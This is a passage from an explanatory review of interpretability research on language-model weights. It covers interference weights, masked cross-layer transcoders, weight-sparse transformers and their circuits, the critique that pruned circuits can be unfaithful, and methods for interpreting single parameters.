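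Turner and colleagues suggest that the model may have this kind of structure, grouping tokens by language or part of speech. If so, describing its rules token by token would produce a dense set of weights even if the rules were simple. The model has far fewer original parameters than virtual weights, but most of the directions those parameters connect have no obvious meaning.

The argument is plausible but untested, because nobody has found a better basis for this model and counted the helpful weights in it. The joint ranking that Arora and colleagues learned in the artificial network also suggests that better scores are possible. Learning a joint ranking for all the weights looks feasible in a model as small as the one-layer model, and would directly test whether the score or the basis is the bigger problem.

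*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) offers one candidate for a different basis. The method splits each of a model's weight matrices into many simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. The pieces must add up to the original matrix, and only a few should be necessary on any one input. Removing any combination of the others, even one chosen to do the most damage, should leave the output nearly unchanged.

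They applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. It gave a better trade-off between the number of active units and reconstruction accuracy than transcoders did, and its pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features. The method can also divide attention layers into pieces that span several heads. Turner and colleagues, in contrast, kept each head whole, and they think their four heads probably have mixed functions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that explanations of single inputs in terms of such pieces should combine into a more global description.

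Changing the basis in this way wouldn't eliminate interference, however. The pieces still write to and read from the same residual stream, so they have virtual weights between them, and Turner and colleagues expect to find similar accidental connections. They propose using effectiveness and helpfulness to recognise a good basis, in which researchers could discard the vast majority of weights and keep a small set of helpful ones. Their own transcoder had no particular reason to meet that standard, because its training rewarded accurate reconstruction with few active features, but not few connections. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* adds the goal of few connections to dictionary training.

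### What one layer leaves untested

This model has no connections from one feature to another, which are the ones that matter most for reading circuits in larger models. Its features receive input from tokens and positions and send their output straight to the logits. In a deeper model, later layers could amplify the effect of an accidental weight, cancel it or block it at a threshold. The formula for weights into features would miss these changes because it relies on each feature having a fixed effect on the logits.

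Turner and colleagues say that their measures don't scale well to the largest models for most families of weights, and that proxies that need less compute will remain necessary there. The percentages might also be quite different in larger models, since the experiment doesn't show whether the share of helpful weights rises or falls as models get wider and deeper.

Leaving out normalisation made the paths exactly linear. With normalisation, removing one contribution would also change the denominator, so a single weight would affect more than its own target and the exact formula for helpfulness would no longer hold.

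The researchers stopped training while the loss was still falling, so some of the harmful weights might have shrunk with more data. Limited space in the residual stream is a good explanation for the weight from "IN" to "utions", but the experiment doesn't show how much of the interference would remain after longer training. Retraining the model with several widths and training lengths would help separate the effects of limited space and short training.

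## Training models and dictionaries to have fewer connections

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found that removing the least effective weights after training still leaves tens of millions. Researchers can instead penalise or forbid most connections during training, so that only a few are left to read.

In *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, Jacob Drori fitted a dictionary to an ordinary language model and trained the dictionary to have few connections between its features. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained new language models with nearly all their parameters at zero. Neither method changes the weights of the ordinary model. The readable weights belong to an approximation of that model in Drori's work and to a different model in OpenAI's.

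### A mask for every virtual weight

Drori's dictionary has a cross-layer transcoder at each layer and a sparse autoencoder for each attention layer's output. Every virtual weight has a mask M, which is 1 if the two features are connected and 0 if they aren't. The mask is the same on every prompt. Leaving out constant biases, a feature's activation in the masked dictionary is

$$\tilde a_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_s M_{st} V_{st}\, \tilde a_s\Big)$$

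where σ is the dictionary's activation function and the tildes mark activations computed with the masks in place. Each feature also gets a direct input from the token embeddings, which Drori didn't mask.

If the target is an attention feature, V is computed through a head's OV matrix, and the formula multiplies each term by the head's attention weight on that prompt. Connections through attention therefore have fixed weights and masks too, unlike in ERA and TWERA. But the attention patterns come from the original model, so the dictionary doesn't explain where the heads attend.

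Gradient descent makes small adjustments, so it can't directly train a mask M that is either 0 or 1. Drori therefore learns a number m between 0 and 1 for each connection and sets M to 1 if m is above 0.5. The dictionary computes its output with M, but the training algorithm calculates gradients as if the dictionary had used m, a method called a straight-through estimator. A penalty on the masks pushes every m down, so a connection should remain only if it reduces the error enough to outweigh the penalty.

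The training objective has four parts:

$$L = \alpha_1 L_{recon} + \alpha_2 \tilde L_{recon} + \alpha_3 L_{faithful} + \alpha_4 L_{mask}$$

$L_{mask}$ is the penalty, and $\tilde L_{recon}$ is the masked dictionary's error in reproducing the original model's attention and MLP outputs. $L_{recon}$ is the same error when the features read the original model's activations directly, with no masks. Without $L_{recon}$, early errors would accumulate across layers and make training unstable. The masked dictionary could also produce the right outputs through computations the original model doesn't use, so $L_{faithful}$ keeps it close to the unmasked one.

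In principle, the masks can remove accidental weights without losing the inhibitors that coactivation scores miss. Closing the mask between the unrelated Portuguese and basketball features lowers the penalty without raising the error. Closing the mask on a source that keeps its target off would raise the error, because the target would turn on where it should be off, so training would tend to keep that connection.

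### Reconstruction, dead features and interference

Drori tested the method on Pythia-70m, a six-layer model with about 70 million parameters. Each dictionary had 4,096 features and was trained on 200 million tokens. Drori varied the strength of the mask penalty and measured how much of the original activations the dictionaries failed to reproduce.

The error fell as the number of connections rose, but it was always high. Even with every mask open, the masked dictionary did worse than standard ones, because each layer reads the slightly wrong output of the layers before it. Many features also died, meaning they were never active on about a million test tokens. Standard dictionaries trained the same way also had many dead features, so the masks probably aren't the main cause, although more features died when the masks were in use.

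Drori then examined some of the features in a version with about 100 connections per live feature. Many connections made sense. A feature for biographies, especially the parts about education, traced back to features for words like "university" and "faculty". Other connections did not make sense. For example, one feature is active on tokens that follow a "y", but one of its strongest sources is active after words like "digital", "visual" and "real".

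That odd connection could be interference that survived training, or the features themselves could be poor. Drori argues that the masks will remove weights between features that never coactivate, but didn't measure how much interference was left. Drori also didn't compare the result with the largest virtual weights of a standard dictionary, but doubted that the masked version gives much more insight, and expected obvious gains only with fewer than 20 connections per feature. The experiment shows that the method runs and finds some sensible connections, but provides no evidence yet that it works better than simply listing the large weights.

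Another limit is shown by a feature for capitalised words after "of", which had 169 sources. Most of them seemed to be active on "of" in different contexts, and a single "of" feature would have needed only one connection. Masks can't replace 169 narrow features with a broad one, so this is again a problem with the basis. Drori suggests using a kind of autoencoder that splits features less. But a model may need "animal" for one computation and "elephant" for another, and standard training discourages a dictionary from having both.

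The masks also take a lot of memory. Even this small experiment needed at least a billion, and the number grows with the square of the dictionary's size. Drori proposes training without masks at first, then using coactivation statistics to pick perhaps 1,000 candidate connections per feature. That would save memory but exclude any source that always silences its target.

### Transformers with nearly all weights at zero

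Gao and colleagues made the language model itself sparse. After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The models started dense and became sparser over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest ones. Most had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, and all of them were trained only on Python code.

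Each neuron in these models reads and writes only a few channels (single coordinates of the residual stream), which favors keeping a concept in one place. Neurons and channels can then serve as the features, so the models don't need a dictionary.

Virtual weights between neurons also become sparse. If one neuron writes to four of the 2,048 channels and a later one reads from four picked at random, the chance that they share a channel is about 0.8 percent. The virtual weight is exactly zero for the other 99 percent of such pairs, whereas in a dense model practically every pair has a nonzero one. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes this as a straightforward way to be sure that there are no interference weights, but that is too strong for the weights that remain. The 2025 paper acknowledges that in more complex tasks, concepts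 are often still spread over several nodes that also do other jobs. A surviving weight could therefore help with one job and interfere with another.

To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they trained masks to keep as few of the model's nodes (its neurons, attention channels, and reads from and writes to the residual stream) as possible while the model still did the task well. They fixed every deleted node at its average activation. At equal task performance, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss.

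Part of that reduction is automatic, because a sparser model has fewer weights between any given set of nodes. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports little reduction beyond this in a vision transformer pruned after training. At 70 and 90 percent sparsity, the model's circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, but they didn't take up a smaller share of the remaining weights.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to describe completely. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double quotation marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. These two neurons and the two attention channels they feed have only 41 connections to the rest of the network,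 including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without choosing a task first, as a readable set of fixed weights should allow.

The researchers are less hopeful about their other examples. A circuit for counting nested brackets uses six channels with 283 connections, and the simplified description leaves out parts with another 1,217. But they tested their explanation of this circuit on new inputs. They thought the model averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text, so an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it close a list one time too many, and a very long list should dilute the signal. Both predictions were right, and the long lists also caused errors in the unpruned model.

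Making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones.

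### Readable circuits that the model doesn't use

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The main result mostly held. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models needed fewer nodes than the dense one, and on the third task, two of them did. Drori counted nodes instead of connections, so this advantage isn't just an automatic result of sparse models having fewer connections. The circuits also looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that they were inaccurate descriptions of what the full model does.

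In the clearest test, Drori used pruning to look for a circuit that the model shouldn't have. After a phrase like "when rita went to the woods,", the test counted "when" as the correct next word for female names and "is" for male ones. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers a probability of around 95 percent. The sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he" as the answers, took about 10 nodes, but the 30-node circuit was still small enough to be mistaken for a real finding.

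One commenter on Drori's post gave a plausible explanation. Suppose two nodes add 5 and −5 to the logit for "when". Their contributions cancel in the full model, but deleting only the second node raises the logit by 5. With thousands of nodes to choose from, pruning can produce an answer through the choice of which nodes to delete, even if the remaining nodes never produced it in the full model.

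The circuits that made sense had problems too. In the full model, the attention head that mattered for pronouns attended strongly to the name. In the pruned model, it attended equally to every token and still worked, because the only signals left for it to copy were active on names. Some nodes also changed meaning. In a pruned circuit, one node marked the gender of the first name, but in the full model its value at the final token didn't depend on that name at all.

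Such errors affect predictions on new inputs. Drori used prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the answer should match the gender of the first name. Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the opposite gender to the second name. The full model was right on 81 percent of prompts with two names of the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on this shortcut. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target. Many of these produced circuits that used the shortcut and failed almost completely on same-gender prompts.

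Normalisation explains part of this. Deleting nodes shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation scales up the remaining signal. When Drori froze the scale at its value in the full model, circuits grew much larger. They generalised better in one model and worse in another.

Gao and colleagues had argued that fixing irrelevant nodes at their averages should hurt performance far more often than help it, and so was unlikely to make circuits look simpler than they are. The nonsense circuit casts doubt on this argument but doesn't refute it, because Drori set deleted nodes to zero. With averages, the circuit for the pronoun task had around 100 nodes, and Drori later thought circuits found this way might have been more faithful. Someone apparently from the OpenAI team replied that the evidence that nodes change their behaviour was "very crisp". They were also surprised by the effect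 of zeros, since averages had usually given smaller circuits in the team's own experiments.

The commenter who explained the cancellation also suggested a stricter test. After the researcher chooses which nodes to keep, an adversary chooses which of the others to delete to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that works only under a particular set of deletions would fail. Bushnaq and colleagues use this kind of test when splitting a model's weights into pieces. They say it proved important for identifying which pieces matter on a prompt, and that this casts some doubt on most other methods for finding such subnetworks.

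Drori's criticism is about pruning, not sparse training. The weights in the circuits are real weights of the sparse model, and the 41 connections around the string-closing nodes exist with or without pruning. The mistake comes from deleting everything else and assuming that the remaining nodes still work as before.

### One weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the full model and removing one weight at a time. For each weight, they looked for a short rule describing the tokens on which it matters, using ordinary text rather than a chosen task.

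The researchers removed the weight and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read those passages and proposed 100 rules as short Python functions, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". To score a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule was true, and then only where it was false.

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.340 to 2.341. If restoring the weight only where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.3401, this recovers 90 percent of the increase. If restoring it only on the other tokens recovers 10 percent, the rule covers nearly all the tokens where the weight matters. The score is the smaller of the first share and one minus the second, so here it is 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and holds on at most half of all tokens. Within that limit, a rule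 that picks tokens at random would score at most about 0.5 on average.

The table shows the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed. For the last column, the average score over ten new text samples had to be reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
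| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which matches none of the columns. Sparse models did better with all four language models that the researchers used to write rules, but the percentages differed by up to 30 points depending on which one they used.

Some of the gap may come from the test's limits. Single weights in the dense models rarely had a large effect on the loss, and scores for tiny effects are mostly noise. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed.

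Reading single weights can reveal inhibition that a description of when a neuron is active would leave out. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron looks like a detector for verbs of speech such as "whispered". Six of its 20 strongest input weights matter on those verbs. Three negative ones matter on verbs like "thought" and "believed" and keep the neuron from responding to them.

The rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. Most rules look at a single token, and Python functions of nearby tokens can't express conditions such as whether a phrase refers to a person. Some of the 85 percent of weights that failed in OpenAI's model may therefore have a simple role that the method can't describe. Even so, most of the nonzero weights in the sparsest kind of model available lack a reliable description.

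### Which readable weights are evidence about a deployed model?

The models that people use are dense, so a result from a sparse model needs some link to a dense one. Gao and colleagues tried to build this link with bridges, which translate a dense model's activations into a sparse model's and back. They put a bridge before every attention and MLP layer and trained the bridges together with the sparse model, so that a computation could start in one model and finish in the other with nearly the same predictions.

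They then changed a single channel in the sparse model and translated the change into a four-layer dense model. Changing the channel for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. Changing a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon also raised the dense model's probability of a colon, but less steeply.

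The researchers picked these two channels by hand. The tests also concern activations, so they suggest that both models represent the type of quotation mark at that layer, but not that they compute it through the same connections. Without a bridge, the evidence linking sparse and dense models is even weaker. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models tend to do poorly on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.94 between two dense models. But two models can do poorly on the same tokens and still work in different ways.

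A readable weight in a sparse transformer is therefore direct evidence only about that transformer. If a company deployed such a model, its readable weights would be the best evidence about it, but the cost makes deployment unlikely.

The deployed model's own weights need no link to it, but in ordinary dense models almost none of them can be interpreted individually. The pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues extract may avoid this problem, because they add up to the model's weights.

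Dictionary weights are in between, because the dictionary is fitted to the deployed model. A strong connection in the dictionary is a reason to expect a similar effect in that model, which researchers can test by intervening on the model. The evidence is weaker if the dictionary reproduces the model poorly, or if it uses shortcuts, as CLTs sometimes do, instead of taking the same steps as the model.

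In a weight-sparse transformer, a weight of zero has no effect on any input. A missing connection in a masked dictionary is much weaker evidence that there is no interaction, because training closes a mask when the connection makes little difference on ordinary text. The deployed model still has the interference, which could matter on an unusual input.
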